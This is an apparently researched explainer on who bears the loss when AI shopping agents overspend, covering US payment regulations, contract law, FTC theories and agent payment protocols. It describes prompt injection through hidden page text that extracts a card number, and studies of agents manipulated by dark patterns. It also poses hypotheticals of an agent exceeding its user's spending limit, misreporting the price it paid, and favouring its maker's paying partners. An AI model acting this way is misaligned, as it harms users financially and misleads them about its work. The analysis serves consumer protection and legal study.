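Australian officials issued their own advice on AI agents in November 2026. Australian consumer law already bans misleading conduct in business, even if unintentional, so a company gains little by saying it did not foresee what its software would do. In 2020, a federal court applied that law to the ranking algorithm of Trivago, a hotel comparison site. Trivago had given the impression that it would find travellers the cheapest room, but its algorithm gave significant weight to how much booking sites paid per click. The company later had to pay a A$44.7 million penalty. A shopping agent that favoured sellers who paid its maker could mislead people in a similar way.

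### California's ban on blaming the AI

In lawsuits over harm allegedly caused by AI, California's Assembly Bill 316 bars defendants who developed, modified or used the AI from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. The law has been in force since 1 January 2026.

The only defence the law removes is that the AI acted on its own. A defendant can still argue that the AI did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was partly at fault. The plaintiff also still needs a valid claim under some other law. If an agent books a flight for the wrong week, its maker cannot avoid liability by saying that the agent chose the date itself, but it can argue that the customer typed the wrong date.

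Foreseeability may therefore become the main dispute. A company that cannot defend itself by blaming the agent may argue instead that no reasonable developer could have predicted what the agent did. That argument requires evidence about what the company knew and tested, and it would be hard to make if customers had already reported flights booked for the wrong week.

The word "used" is broad enough to cover customers as well as companies, which consumers may not expect. Suppose a Californian tells an agent to sell an old bicycle, and the agent describes it as new. If the buyer sues, the seller cannot argue in defense that the agent made up the description by itself. The seller could still blame the agent's maker for part of the harm, but would have to show what the maker did wrong.

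### Do "the user acts" and "the company answers" conflict?

The Ninth Circuit and the regulators have mostly answered different questions. The panel considered who enters a computer, because the CFAA makes unauthorised entry unlawful. Consumer law concerns whether a business misled people or treated them unfairly. A user can therefore be the one who accesses Amazon while Perplexity remains responsible for how the Assistant behaves there, just as a carmaker is responsible for faulty brakes even though the driver operates the car.

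If Meta's agent, Muse, works enough like Comet, the user may be the one who gains access when Muse opens an Amazon account. But Meta told people that Muse could not see their passwords. If that turned out to be false, the FTC could accuse Meta of deception regardless of which computer had contacted Amazon. The FTC made the same kind of accusation against Amazon over its promises to delete Alexa recordings.

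The Ninth Circuit called the Assistant a tool, while the CMA compares an agent to an employee. Both descriptions leave responsibility with a person or a company, and California's law prevents a defendant from shifting it to the software.

A conflict arises when a company uses "the user acts" to claim that the user agreed to the result. Perplexity could argue that a customer who sends the Assistant to Amazon has made every purchase that follows, but the August ruling does not require a court to accept this. Deciding that a customer entered a shop does not establish what the customer agreed to buy there. Similarly, the parents in the app store cases had handed over their tablets, but this did not establish that they had agreed to the purchases. Companies will still be tempted to make the argument because they would like to describe their agents as simple tools in court while advertising them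 as capable personal shoppers.

Who made the choice that caused the harm is a better test than how the data was routed. If a user tells an agent to buy concert tickets in bulk under false names, the user made that choice, and Ferguson's dissent in the Rytr case would be a good reason not to blame the maker automatically. If the user asks for one ticket and the agent buys four, the user did not choose the other three. The maker designed the agent and can test and change it, so the maker is better able than the user to prevent the mistake.

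This test is harder to apply when several companies have influenced the choice. The owner who wants the dog fed for under $50 a month might end up with a yearly subscription because the request was vague, the agent favored discounts, and the shop displayed the subscription more prominently than the single bag. The owner gave the instruction, the maker decided how the agent would interpret it, and the shop designed the page, so a court could find more than one of them responsible. Payment rules would largely determine who bears the loss until the dispute is settled.

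Fewer of these difficulties arise when Alexa+ buys from Amazon's own shop. Amazon makes the agent, offers it to the customer and runs the checkout page, so it cannot blame an outside developer or retailer. Customers who use an independent agent may have a wider choice of sellers, but they have more companies to deal with when something goes wrong.

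## Who bears the loss when an agent buys the wrong thing

Suppose Nora asks an AI agent to buy headphones for less than $150, and the agent buys a $380 pair with a paid trial that renews every month. No thief is involved, and the shop delivers what the agent ordered. Under current US payment rules, Nora would probably bear the loss, whether she paid by debit or credit card.

### One order, four sets of information

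Nora typed, "Buy me wireless headphones for under $150, to arrive by Friday." She had given the agent her card details and shop login weeks earlier. The agent found a page headed "From $129", where the shop had already selected a $380 model and ticked a box for a sound-tuning app, which cost $5 for the first month and $15 a month after that. The agent treated $129 as the price and placed the order.

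| Who | What they had at the time |
|---|---|
| Nora | Her own instruction |
| The agent | The instruction, the words "From $129", the $380 model and the ticked box |
| The shop | An order from Nora's account for the $380 model and the trial, with her address and card |
| The bank | A request from the shop to charge $385 to Nora's card |

The charge is $235 over Nora's limit, and the app will cost another $180 over the following year if she does not cancel it.

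Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) describes a similar purchase, in which an agent buys a shirt after its user told it only to find one. Each company's records may be accurate, but none connects the charge to the task. The shop sees a valid permission that the user may have granted weeks before, while the limit on today's task stays with the company that runs the agent. Likewise, Nora's bank cannot tell that she asked for something cheaper.

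### If Nora paid by debit card

Debit card payments fall under Regulation E, the federal rule on electronic transfers from bank accounts. It limits what customers can lose, but only if a transfer was unauthorised. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) publishes the rule with official comments. Under the CFPB's *§ 1005.2 Definitions*, an unauthorised transfer has to meet three conditions:

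1. A person other than the account holder initiated it.
2. That person had no actual authority to do so.
3. The account holder received no benefit from it.

An exception applies to account holders who give someone else an "access device", meaning a card, a code or another way into the account. They are responsible for that person's transfers until they tell the bank to stop accepting them. Under an official comment, the account holder is "fully liable" when a relative or co-worker who was given the device goes beyond what the account holder allowed.

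The exception can be harsh. BankersOnline, a website that answers bankers' questions about regulation, discussed a customer who gave her card details to her daughter only to pay the daughter's legal fees. The daughter also used them to get her boyfriend out of jail. BankersOnline called this one of the few occasions when Regulation E favours the card issuer.

Nora's agent resembles the daughter, except that it is software, and Regulation E defines a "person" as a human being or an organisation. This difference does not help Nora much, because she seems to lose on either view of who initiated the transfer:

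- If the agent is Nora's tool, which is how the Ninth Circuit saw Perplexity's agent under computer crime law, Nora initiated the transfer herself and the first condition fails.
- If the company that runs the agent initiated it, the company counts as a person, but Nora gave it her card details, so the exception applies.

The Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), a white paper from a trade group for retail banks, leaves open whether letting an agent into an account counts as providing an access device, and what happens if the agent then exceeds its instructions. The bank has to prove that a transfer was authorised, which could help a customer whose agent kept poor records. But Nora would find it hard to deny that she gave the agent her card.

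Nora would be better off if a criminal had caused the charge. Suppose hidden text on a fake shop's page tricked her agent into revealing her card number, and a thief then spent $385. The official comments treat a transfer as unauthorised when someone got the access device from the consumer by fraud, and Nora could argue that tricking her agent amounts to tricking her. If so, eCFR's *§ 1005.6 Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers* would cap her loss at $50 if she told the bank within two business days of learning of the theft, or $500 if she took longer. She would also have to report any unauthorised charge within 60 days of the bank sending the statement, or risk unlimited liability for later ones.

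### If Nora paid by credit card

Regulation Z caps a credit cardholder's liability for unauthorised use at $50, but its definition of unauthorised use is less generous to the customer than Regulation E's. Under the CFPB's *§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions*, use is unauthorised only if the person had no "actual, implied, or apparent authority" and the cardholder received no benefit. Regulation E mentions only actual authority.

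Nora gave the agent actual authority to buy headphones under $150. The shop could argue that the agent also had apparent authority to go beyond that, because the order came from her account with her card and address and mentioned no limit. State law decides whether the agent had apparent authority. Under an official comment, cardholders who give their card to someone who exceeds their permission are liable for that person's charges until they notify the card issuer.

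All of this assumes that software can have authority. American agency law traditionally treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it, not as a legal agent. A court could therefore decide that the AI agent had no authority, but it would probably then treat the purchase as Nora's own rather than as unauthorised.

If a cardholder disputes a charge, the issuer must investigate reasonably before making the cardholder pay. It may check where the goods went, whether the cardholder usually shops with that seller, and how the purchase compares with earlier ones. These checks are good at catching thieves. In Nora's case, they would show that a shop she uses sent headphones to her home, so the charge would look genuine.

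The benefit condition is another obstacle, since Nora now has a $380 pair of headphones. The Consumer Bankers Association cites a Connecticut case, *Citibank v. Gifesman* (2001), in which a man received $25 a month for letting someone else be a secondary user on his credit card account. The court held that he could not claim unauthorised use, even if a third person might have made the charges, because he had benefited from the arrangement. Nora's position would be stronger if she returned the headphones unopened.

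Nora should also deal with the app quickly. In a case published by FindLaw, a company disputed charges an employee had made on its American Express card. Both sides agreed that the employee had no actual or implied authority, so the result depended on apparent authority. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held that the company could create that authority by continuing to pay its monthly statements without checking them. If Nora paid several of the $15 renewals without complaint, a bank could use the same reasoning to argue that she had accepted them.

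Credit cards give Nora a second way to dispute the charge. Regulation Z has a separate procedure for billing errors, which include charges for goods the customer did not accept. If she refused the delivery, she could try that procedure without proving that the agent lacked authority. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports that panellists at a payments conference discussed the different grounds for disputing credit and debit purchases. With a debit card, Nora could at least stop future renewals by telling her bank three business days before the next one.

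### Whether Nora has a contract with the shop

Getting money back from a bank does not cancel a purchase. If Nora had a valid contract, the shop could still demand payment after a successful dispute.

The main law is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model statute from 1999. Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI* reports that the District of Columbia and every state except New York have adopted it. UETA defines an electronic agent as a program that someone uses to start or respond to transactions without a person reviewing each one. Under section 14, as published in the Michigan Legislature's *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (2000), two electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of" what they did or agreed. Nora therefore cannot get out of the purchase just because she never saw the $380 price.

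The drafters of this rule mainly had preset programs in mind, such as a factory's system that reorders parts when stock runs low. A business that sets up such a system knows roughly what it will order. The drafters also foresaw that software might one day act autonomously, and they left the courts to adapt the definition. A court could say that the statute allows the agents to form a contract but does not settle whether Nora is bound by one outside her instructions. This question is more explicit in the federal E-SIGN Act, which also applies in New York and protects contracts made by electronic agents only if the agents' actions are legally attributable to the person who would be bound.

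Section 10 of UETA also covers mistakes. The West Virginia Legislature's *§39A-1-10. Effect of change or error* lets an individual undo the effect of an error made in dealing with another party's electronic agent. The rule applies only if that agent gave the individual no chance to prevent or correct the error. The individual must also report the mistake promptly, return the goods as instructed, and not have benefited from them.

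This rule suits a person who types 11 instead of 1 on a checkout page that has no confirmation step, but Nora typed the right number. Her agent made the mistake, and the statute refers to an error "made by the individual". She could answer that if the agent is merely her tool, its mistakes should count as hers, just as a slip of the finger would. That would be fair, since shops and banks will rely on the same idea to hold her to the purchase. But the shop could still defeat her claim by showing that its checkout page displayed the $385 total before the agent confirmed the order, which gave the agent an opportunity to correct the mistake.

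That leaves the ordinary law of mistake, under which a court may cancel a contract if the seller knew or should have known that the buyer had made an error. The shop could not tell from one order that anything was wrong, but after hundreds of complaints from people whose agents had misread "From $129", it would have a much harder time claiming ignorance. The shop also preselected the expensive model and the trial, which could raise questions under the FTC's unfairness test.

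Nora's easiest remedy may be the shop's returns policy. US law gives online shoppers no general right to change their minds, so the shop could charge her for postage, keep the $5 or refuse an opened box.

### If her child gave the instruction

Now suppose Nora set no task, but her ten-year-old son picked up her tablet and told the agent to buy the $380 headphones, and it did.

Nora's debit card claim is now stronger. Her son is not the account holder, he had no permission, and she gave her card to the agent's maker, not to him. The bank could reply that a tablet with a logged-in agent is a means of access to the account, and that she let him use it. If she had allowed him to order things for up to $20, the bank would have a better argument, because the comment on relatives who exceed their authority would apply. A parent who permits small purchases could therefore lose more than one who has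 never discussed shopping with the child.

With a credit card, the question is again whether the boy had implied or apparent authority. In the FTC's case against Amazon over billing for children's in-app purchases, Judge Coughenour was reluctant to extend apparent authority to children, but that case did not concern the rules for card issuers. If the boy had no authority, Nora might not owe even $50. An official comment to Regulation Z bars issuers from imposing any liability when someone without authority orders goods online using only the card number and other details printed on the card.

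She would probably have to return the headphones to keep the refund, since her household would otherwise benefit from them. She would also have to show who gave the instruction. The bank would see the same order as before, placed from her account and sent to her address, and a log of typed words does not show who typed them. A recording of a spoken instruction would be better evidence, which gives parents a reason to want an assistant to keep recordings they might otherwise want deleted.

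### What Google's payment protocol records

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is a technical standard for payments by agents. An earlier version of its specification acknowledged that existing payment systems assume a human is making the purchase, which leaves it unclear who is liable when an agent does.

AP2 relies on "mandates", digitally signed records of what a user has approved. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes a Checkout Mandate for the goods and a linked Payment Mandate for the money, each with a receipt. If Nora is present to approve the purchase, it works roughly like this:

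1. The agent fills a basket, and the shop prepares a checkout with the final price.
2. Nora reviews the checkout and signs both mandates.
3. The service that holds her card details verifies the Payment Mandate and releases what the agent needs to pay.
4. The shop verifies that the Checkout Mandate matches the checkout it prepared, and takes the payment.
5. The receipts show what happened, and either side can use them in a dispute.

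At the second step Nora would see $385 and could refuse. If she approved it without looking, the shop could use the signed record against her.

The agent can also shop while Nora is away. For this, she signs open mandates in advance, which set limits such as the permitted shops and items, according to Eco's *AP2 Agent Payments Protocol Explained*. PayPal lists budgets, product categories and timing among the conditions a user can pre-approve. If Nora signs a limit of $150, a $385 payment should fail verification and not go through. This would protect her better than any refund rule, because the shop would never take the money.

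However, the limits work only if someone or something correctly turns Nora's sentence into conditions that a computer can check, and she said nothing about subscriptions. If the agent had chosen the $129 model and the $5 trial, the first payment would have been $134, within her limit. The total would reach $149 after one renewal and $164 after two. A limit on the first payment alone would not catch the renewal charges. Fortune's article recommends that the agent's provider keep the original request and have the user approve the structured version before the agent starts. It also recommends a check before each action and records that reveal any later changes.

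Even a perfect record does not determine who pays. *Protocol Deep Dive*, a summary of an earlier version of AP2, quotes a principle that liability should fall on the AI agent only if a "load-bearing decision" it made was wrong. That version also distinguished wrong products the user had approved from those the user had not. The principle is sensible, and in this case it would make the agent's provider responsible for misreading "From $129". But AP2 is not a law, and whoever decides a dispute, such as a card network or a court, would still apply its own rules.

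Mastercard has its own system for proving what a customer intended. *Verifiable Intent* explains that companies can use the system to verify the details of a transaction in a dispute while sharing as little other information as possible. The system could help Nora prove that she set a limit of $150, but that proof would not help her if her bank considers her responsible for purchases that exceed it.

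In July 2026, Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act, which would require certain agents to keep real-time records of what they do for users. It would also have NIST, the US standards agency, identify or develop ways to verify that a user authorized an agent. According to Fortune, the bill would not expressly require records that link a user's request to the final outcome across different companies, the link missing in Nora's case.

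### The banks' warning

On 22 September 2026, six banks (Bank of America, Capital One, NatWest, ING, ASB Bank and the Commonwealth Bank of Australia) warned that shopping through AI agents could lead to more scams, fraud and data breaches. The Express Tribune's *Int'l banks warn AI shopping bots raise scam, fraud and data-privacy risks* (2026) quotes their report as finding that consumers worry that agents will "buy the wrong thing or spend too much". The report adds that consumers do not know whether they are protected or whom to ask for help.

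The banks singled out agents that ask for card details and type them directly into websites. They also worried that agents might steer users towards payment methods with weaker protections. The Consumer Bankers Association had made a similar point in January about stablecoins, a type of cryptocurrency with a steady price. An agent might choose them to save on card fees, and then neither Regulation E nor Regulation Z might cover Nora's purchase.

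Banks proposed that they and shops should be told when an agent is involved, that agents' decisions should be more transparent, and that different companies' systems should work together. They also want an auditable record that starts with the customer's request, according to PYMNTS's *Banks Call for Audit Trail From AI Shopping Instructions to Payment Outcome* (2026). This record would help honest customers, but it would also help banks reject claims, and the banks have a commercial interest in keeping payments on cards. Other payment companies were already pressing ahead with the technology when the banks made these proposals, as Pizzolato's *Are banks falling behind on agentic commerce standards?* (2026) pointed out.

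Individual banks soon took a harder line with their own customers. By October, major US banks were finding and removing unauthorised agents from customers' accounts, according to PYMNTS's *Banks Crack Down on Unauthorized AI Agents Operating Inside Customer Accounts* (2026). In November, Citi changed its online user agreement to caution customers against using other companies' agents with its website and app (reported by PYMNTS on 20 November). On 24 November, PYMNTS's *Wells Fargo Tells Customers They Are Responsible for AI Agents* (2026) reported that Wells Fargo had also updated its terms.

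Wells Fargo's statement may change less than it seems to. If Nora's purchase counts as authorised under Regulation E, she was already responsible for it. If a court decided it was unauthorised, the bank's terms could not make her pay more than the regulation allows, because an agreement can lower a customer's liability but not raise it. But customers may still read the terms and give up on valid claims, including claims over theft. PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026) reported that regulators are examining whether banks' policies on agents treat customers unfairly. Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* reported that lawyers expect lawsuits.

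### Who promises to pay

The major card networks go further than federal law by promising that cardholders pay nothing for unauthorised transactions, according to the Consumer Bankers Association. Nora would still have to show that her purchase was unauthorised, so this promise helps victims of theft much more than it helps her.

American Express is the only credit card provider that protects customers against incorrect purchases by AI, according to Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?*, published in November 2026. Nora needs this kind of protection because it concerns the agent's mistake, not its authority to buy. Kiplinger does not explain the conditions. If the protection covered only agents registered with American Express, for example, it would not help someone who had pasted a card number into a different agent.

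A New York enforcement attorney argued at the November payments conference that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions. There is a good case for this. The bank could not have enforced Nora's limit because it never saw it, whereas the provider had her exact words and could have compared them with the total on the checkout page. The provider can also spread the cost of occasional mistakes across all its customers. It would need some protection against people who change their minds and blame the agent, but it could usually disprove their claims with its log of the instruction.

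If the provider made no promise, Nora could still sue it for making a defective product or being careless. Participants at the Consumer Bankers Association's symposium doubted that many people would bring such claims over small sums. Legal fees could easily exceed $235, and many online companies' terms require arbitration and rule out class actions.

The sums are often small for now. A payments executive quoted by Payments Dive said agents mostly make cheap or repeat purchases and also handle subscriptions and bills, but still wanted clear rules on liability. Kiplinger recommends giving an agent a separate bank account with a limited balance. If Nora had put $150 in such an account and had not agreed to overdrafts, her bank would probably have declined the $385 charge.

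## Which legal theories carry over to agents

Even if Nora's bank owes her nothing for the headphones, a regulator may still have a case against the company that made her agent or the shop. The table compares five legal theories from the earlier cases. Some of those cases settled, so the second column gives the fact that mattered most in each, even if no judge ruled on it.

| Theory | Main fact in the earlier case | Do agents share it? | Fit |
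|---|---|---|---|
| Unfair charges | Account holders had not agreed to the charges | Yes, if the agent exceeds a clear instruction | Strong for clear limits, partial for vague requests |
| Deception | Amazon promised to delete data and did not | Yes, if the maker promises something specific | Strong |
| Children's data retention | Amazon knew it had children's recordings and kept them indefinitely | Sometimes, but the maker may not know that a user is a child | Partial |
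| Wiretapping | Alexa recorded people who had not consented | Mainly if the agent has a microphone | Weak |
| ROSCA | Amazon took card details before disclosing Prime's terms | Often, but the seller is usually a different company from the agent's maker | Partial |

### Unfair charges

Amazon lost in 2016 because it billed people for purchases they had not agreed to and often did not know were possible. Nora knew her agent could spend money, which is why she gave it her card. But she agreed only to headphones for under $150, not to the $380 pair or the app. In the Apple case, the FTC majority wrote that the rule against unauthorised charges applies "regardless of the technology", so a company could not escape it merely because an AI placed the order.

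The theory fits well when the user has set a clear limit, because nobody has to guess what the user wanted. If Nora had asked only for "good headphones", a $380 pair might have been a reasonable interpretation of her request. The FTC would then need evidence of what people who type such a request expect to pay.

Apple designed the purchase screen and billed the customer itself, whereas the maker of Nora's agent only placed the order and the shop billed her. The FTC would therefore have to show that the maker's own conduct caused the loss, for example because the agent never compared the final total with her limit.

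### The headphones under the unfairness test

The FTC would have to meet all three conditions of the unfairness test, starting with substantial injury.

Nora's $235 is a small loss, but if 10,000 customers each paid that much over their limits, they would lose $2.35 million in total. The maker could argue that Nora got better headphones for her money, but she didn't ask for them and would have to spend time returning them.

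The maker has a stronger argument about whether Nora could have avoided the harm. It could first argue that she chose to delegate. That is fair for some mistakes, since anyone who asks an agent to pick a birthday present accepts that it may have poor taste. But accepting that risk doesn't mean accepting that the agent will exceed a stated price. The parents in the app store cases had also chosen to hand over their tablets.

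The maker could add that customers can protect themselves by setting a limit. There is good evidence that limits work when the agent knows the price. In *Preference Is Not Permission*, Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan (2026) had sixteen AI models decide on imaginary purchases. When an item cost 20% more than the user's stated ceiling, the models went ahead only 0.4% of the time. A customer who ignored a clear offer to set a limit would therefore have a weaker complaint. Nora set a limit, but it failed because her agent took "From $129" as the price.

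Li, Epperson and colleagues (2026), in *CAVEAT*, tested agents on pages more like the one in Nora's case. They built nine imitation marketplaces and wrote 52 shopping tasks, each with exactly one best product for the user. Each task had a neutral version and a version that used eight common sales techniques, including sponsored placement, preselected extras and low-stock warnings. Products and prices were the same in both. Agents from five model families bought the best product in 78.6% of the neutral runs and 17.3% of the runs with the sales techniques. The pages contained no false prices, and an agent could always find the correct information before buying.

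One of the techniques closely resembled "From $129". The search results showed the price of a basic version, but the price of the version the user needed appeared only on the product's own page. Using this technique alone, Li and colleagues got one model, GPT-5.6-Terra on a low reasoning setting, to buy the wrong product in 35 of 60 runs, and in all 35 it bought the product with the delayed price.

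These numbers don't show how often agents fail in real shops, because the main experiment used all eight techniques at once as a stress test. Failing to find the best product is also less serious than breaking a limit, because a customer who gets the second-best laptop within budget has not paid an unauthorised charge. But sponsored placement alone cut the score of GPT-5.6-Sol, one of the strongest models tested, from 100% to 63.3%.

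People make some of these mistakes too. *DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2025) compared agents with people on pages with manipulative designs. In 600 tasks on artificial websites, the designs worked on agents about 60% to 79% of the time and on people 31% of the time. The gap was much smaller for designs that slip in extra costs, such as a pre-ticked box. Those worked on people 54.5% of the time, slightly more often than on the most resistant agent. Nora might well have missed the sound-tuning app herself, though she would have had a better chance of noticing a total of $385.

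Developers appear to be able to do more about these failures than users like Nora, who could have written better instructions but could not have changed the software around the model. When Li and colleagues added careful written instructions to search widely and check before buying, GPT-5.6-Terra's success rate on the general retail site rose from 11.7% to 30%. The rate rose to 66.7% when they built similar steps into the software, with a fixed record of the user's request and a tool for checking the evidence before purchase.

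Perhaps she could have told the agent to ask before every purchase. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this kind of protection on 113 people who did not work in software. They supervised a simulated agent through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its task, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group had to approve every action, and it blocked only 59.6% of those that went beyond the task.

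A second group wrote rules in advance for four kinds of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. Its block rate was about 20 percentage points lower than the first group's. Its members chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions the agent asked about. No real money was at stake, and Yan added some people to this group without random assignment.

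Yan's results help both sides. A maker cannot treat a confirmation setting as complete protection, because people approve things they never requested. But someone who reads a clear description of a $25 lounge pass and approves it has consented to the charge, a choice Nora never had. Some participants may also have wanted the pass.

### The benefit of fewer prompts

An agent that asks about everything saves its user little effort, so fewer prompts are a benefit. But in the 2016 case, Judge Coughenour weighed only the benefit of not asking for consent. By that standard, it is hard to see how Nora benefits from not being asked when an order exceeds her limit.

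The maker could compare the total on the checkout page with $150 and contact her only if it was higher. Customers whose orders stayed within their limits would notice nothing. This largely answers Commissioner Wright's objection in the Apple case about slowing everyone down.

Some decisions need a more complicated check. Shimizu and colleagues had a second, cheaper model check whether the product information answered the user's main concern, such as whether a shoe was wide enough. If it did not, the agent had to ask the user. In their tests, this stopped every purchase that a model would have made on missing or conflicting information. At the most permissive setting, the agent asked for confirmation 181 times, compared with 657 if it had always asked. The result probably overstates how well the check works, because the researchers wrote the product descriptions themselves and the check looked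 for the same problem they had put into them.

The checking software that Li and colleagues added made the agent take 2.6 times as long. That could be too slow for a routine grocery order, but most people would probably wait a few more minutes to avoid a $235 mistake.

The FTC would therefore have a good unfairness case if many customers had the same experience as Nora and the maker knew about it. The case would be weaker if the agent had checked the total but the shop had hidden it.

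### Whether an advance instruction is consent to a specific charge

The 2014 settlements with Apple and Google allow users to consent to future charges without a stated amount. By that standard, "Buy my groceries every Friday for up to $100" could be express informed consent to a $90 order that the user never sees, as long as the maker had explained the terms of the permission and how to withdraw it. The instruction would not cover a $110 order. The settlements bind only the two companies, but they are the most detailed statement of what the FTC has accepted.

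An instruction such as "get whatever you think is best" is much harder to treat as consent to a particular charge. In the Apple case, Commissioner Ohlhausen wrote that companies must tell customers before billing them "what they may be charged for and when", according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Announces $32.5M Settlement with Apple Inc*. A user who gives an open-ended instruction doesn't know what the charge will be for or when it will come, and has agreed only to let the agent choose. That may be enough for an ordinary $20 purchase, but it is poor evidence that the user agreed to an expensive or recurring one.

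Many people don't want to give such broad permission. Shimizu and colleagues cite a survey of 25,590 people in which 74% would delegate routine shopping tasks but only about one in ten would let an agent complete a purchase alone. In their own study, fifteen people played the part of the customer. Even when a product suited the customer, had a normal price and could go back to the shop, 37 of their 63 answers were against buying it automatically. The fifteen also disagreed a great deal with one another, so a maker cannot safely assume that one reading of "buy it for me" suits everyone. (Two of the fifteen were authors of the study, but leaving them out did not change the main results.)

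European law is less flexible because Article 8(2) of the Consumer Rights Directive requires the consumer to explicitly acknowledge the obligation to pay. Busch, a German law professor, writes in *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection* (2026), a paper for the Brussels think tank Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), that it is unclear whether an agent can do this for a consumer. Busch argues that EU consumer law assumes a human buyer who looks at a screen. An agent that communicates directly with a shop's software does not use a button, so the directive's rule on button labels cannot work as written.

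Busch would keep the rule's purpose but change the method. Lawmakers could clarify that an agent may acknowledge the obligation to pay, and could build the required information and consent into the technical protocols that agents and shops use. If a person confirms each purchase, fairly light rules may be enough. If the agent buys alone, Busch suggests stricter design requirements and perhaps a fresh human confirmation above a certain value. A $200 threshold, for example, would have stopped Nora's order.

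### Deception

The FTC's claims about deleted Alexa recordings were straightforward because Amazon had broken specific promises. Companies make similar promises about agents, as Meta has about Muse and passwords. If a maker advertised that its agent never spends more than the user allows, Nora's receipt would prove the claim false in her case, and a regulator could test it with a few hundred trial purchases.

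This makes deception the easiest theory to apply to agents. The FTC would not have to prove substantial injury or decide whether Nora or her agent initiated the payment.

Agents also make statements of their own. Suppose Nora's agent spent $385 and then reported, "I found headphones for $129." A court would have to decide whether to treat that report as a statement by the maker. The Canadian tribunal in *Moffatt* held Air Canada responsible for what its chatbot told a passenger, and the same reasoning would apply here.

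A maker could avoid many deception claims by promising little, for example by saying that agents make mistakes and that users should check every order. But a warning in small print would not necessarily correct an advertisement that shows the agent shopping while the user sleeps.

### Children's data

COPPA clearly applied to Alexa's children's products because parents had created profiles for their children. The maker of an agent for children would be in Amazon's position if it kept the children's requests indefinitely.

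It is harder to tell whether COPPA applies to a general-purpose agent. A ten-year-old may use a parent's account, as Nora's son did, and may well mention a school or a birthday. The agent may then adjust its answers accordingly. The Alexa case did not raise the question of whether the company then "knows" that it is collecting a child's data and so has to comply.

Agents also have a better reason than Alexa to keep data. Amazon mainly wanted old recordings to improve its speech recognition, but an agent that orders a family's food should remember a child's walnut allergy for years. The amended COPPA rule allows this if the company discloses the purpose and sets a deletion date. The theory does not protect adults, whose data an agent may keep for just as long.

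### Wiretapping

In the Alexa suit, the surviving wiretap claims came from people who had not accepted Amazon's terms and whose conversations Alexa had recorded by mistake. An agent with a microphone can make the same mistake, and its maker could face the same claims. Most agents' mistakes don't involve overhearing anyone, though. Wiretap law doesn't apply to the headphones example, for instance, because Nora typed her request.

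Wiretapping claims against agents that read email would probably be difficult under federal law, although intent would be easier to prove than in the Alexa case because the agent opens messages by design. The people who wrote to the user never agreed to let an AI company see their messages, but federal law generally permits an interception if one party consents, and the user is a party. Federal courts have also generally applied the Wiretap Act to messages in transit, while an agent usually reads messages that have already arrived. Plaintiffs would have to rely on stricter state laws or other privacy claims.

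### ROSCA

Judge Chun ruled against Amazon because it collected card details on one page and disclosed Prime's terms on the next. Users often give an agent their card details before they see the terms of a purchase. Nora, for example, gave hers to the agent weeks before the sound-tuning app came up.

ROSCA applies to whoever charges the customer, which in Nora's case was the shop. If the shop stated the renewal terms before the agent entered her card number, it may have met the law's timing requirement. But Congress wrote the law in 2010 and did not say whether a company can disclose terms to a customer by showing them to the customer's software. The shop would have more trouble showing express informed consent, because it had ticked the box itself and Nora had asked only for headphones.

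ROSCA usually wouldn't cover the maker of the agent. It would if the maker sells the subscription, as Amazon would if Alexa+ signed someone up for Prime, or if the agent itself costs a monthly fee.

Agents could make subscriptions easier to cancel as well as to join. EU shops must now give customers a way to withdraw from a contract online, and Busch suggests that they may also need to offer a version that agents can use. Agents could also help American subscribers. For example, an agent could have completed Prime's three-page cancellation process for a customer.

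### Mistakes that earn the maker nothing

Apple took a share of every purchase a child made, and Epic worried that a confirmation screen would reduce impulse purchases. The maker of Nora's agent may earn only a monthly fee, in which case it would gain nothing from her $235 mistake and could lose her as a customer.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives an example of such a mistake. A company authorises an agent to spend up to $20,000 on computer servers, then corrects the limit to the $10,000 it had meant. The agent checked its authority only at the start of several days of negotiation, so it closes a deal above the new limit. Nobody involved wanted this or set out to gain from it. A household could have the same problem if a parent lowered the grocery budget after an agent had started shopping.

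Unfairness does not require a bad motive, so the FTC could still act. But motive helps explain why a company didn't fix a known fault, and without one the fault may look more like an ordinary product defect. Complaints would then matter more, as they did to Ohlhausen in the Apple case. A company that ignored thousands of complaints about its agent would struggle to argue that the problem was an unforeseeable bug.

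### When a shop's page causes the harm

In the earlier cases, the regulator usually sued the company that designed the page. The headline, the preselected headphones and the ticked box in Nora's case all came from the shop. Van Loo (2026) argues that US federal consumer law developed around a buyer and a seller, and is badly suited to markets with other companies in between.

The FTC could sue the shop, but it judges deception from the standpoint of a reasonable consumer, and perhaps only agents read the page. A shop could even hide instructions that human visitors would not see. According to Busch, European law has the same gap because its rules on manipulative design protect people and contain no provision for the agents that act for them. Busch expects agents to resist some tricks that work on people, such as countdown timers, but says the evidence is not yet firm. But Cuvin and colleagues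 found that urgency worked on agents at least twice as often as on people.

The agent's maker could also be liable. In the *Neovi* case, fraudsters used a company's website to create cheques on other people's bank accounts. The Ninth Circuit held that the company had itself caused injury, because it created and delivered the cheques without properly verifying who had ordered them. A maker that knew about misleading "From" prices and still let its agent rely on them could face a similar argument. It would have a better defence if the trick were new and nobody had reported it.

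### Agents that favour their makers' partners

An agent can also follow its instructions and still serve someone other than the user. It might choose $140 headphones from a company that pays the agent's maker, even though a better pair costs $120.

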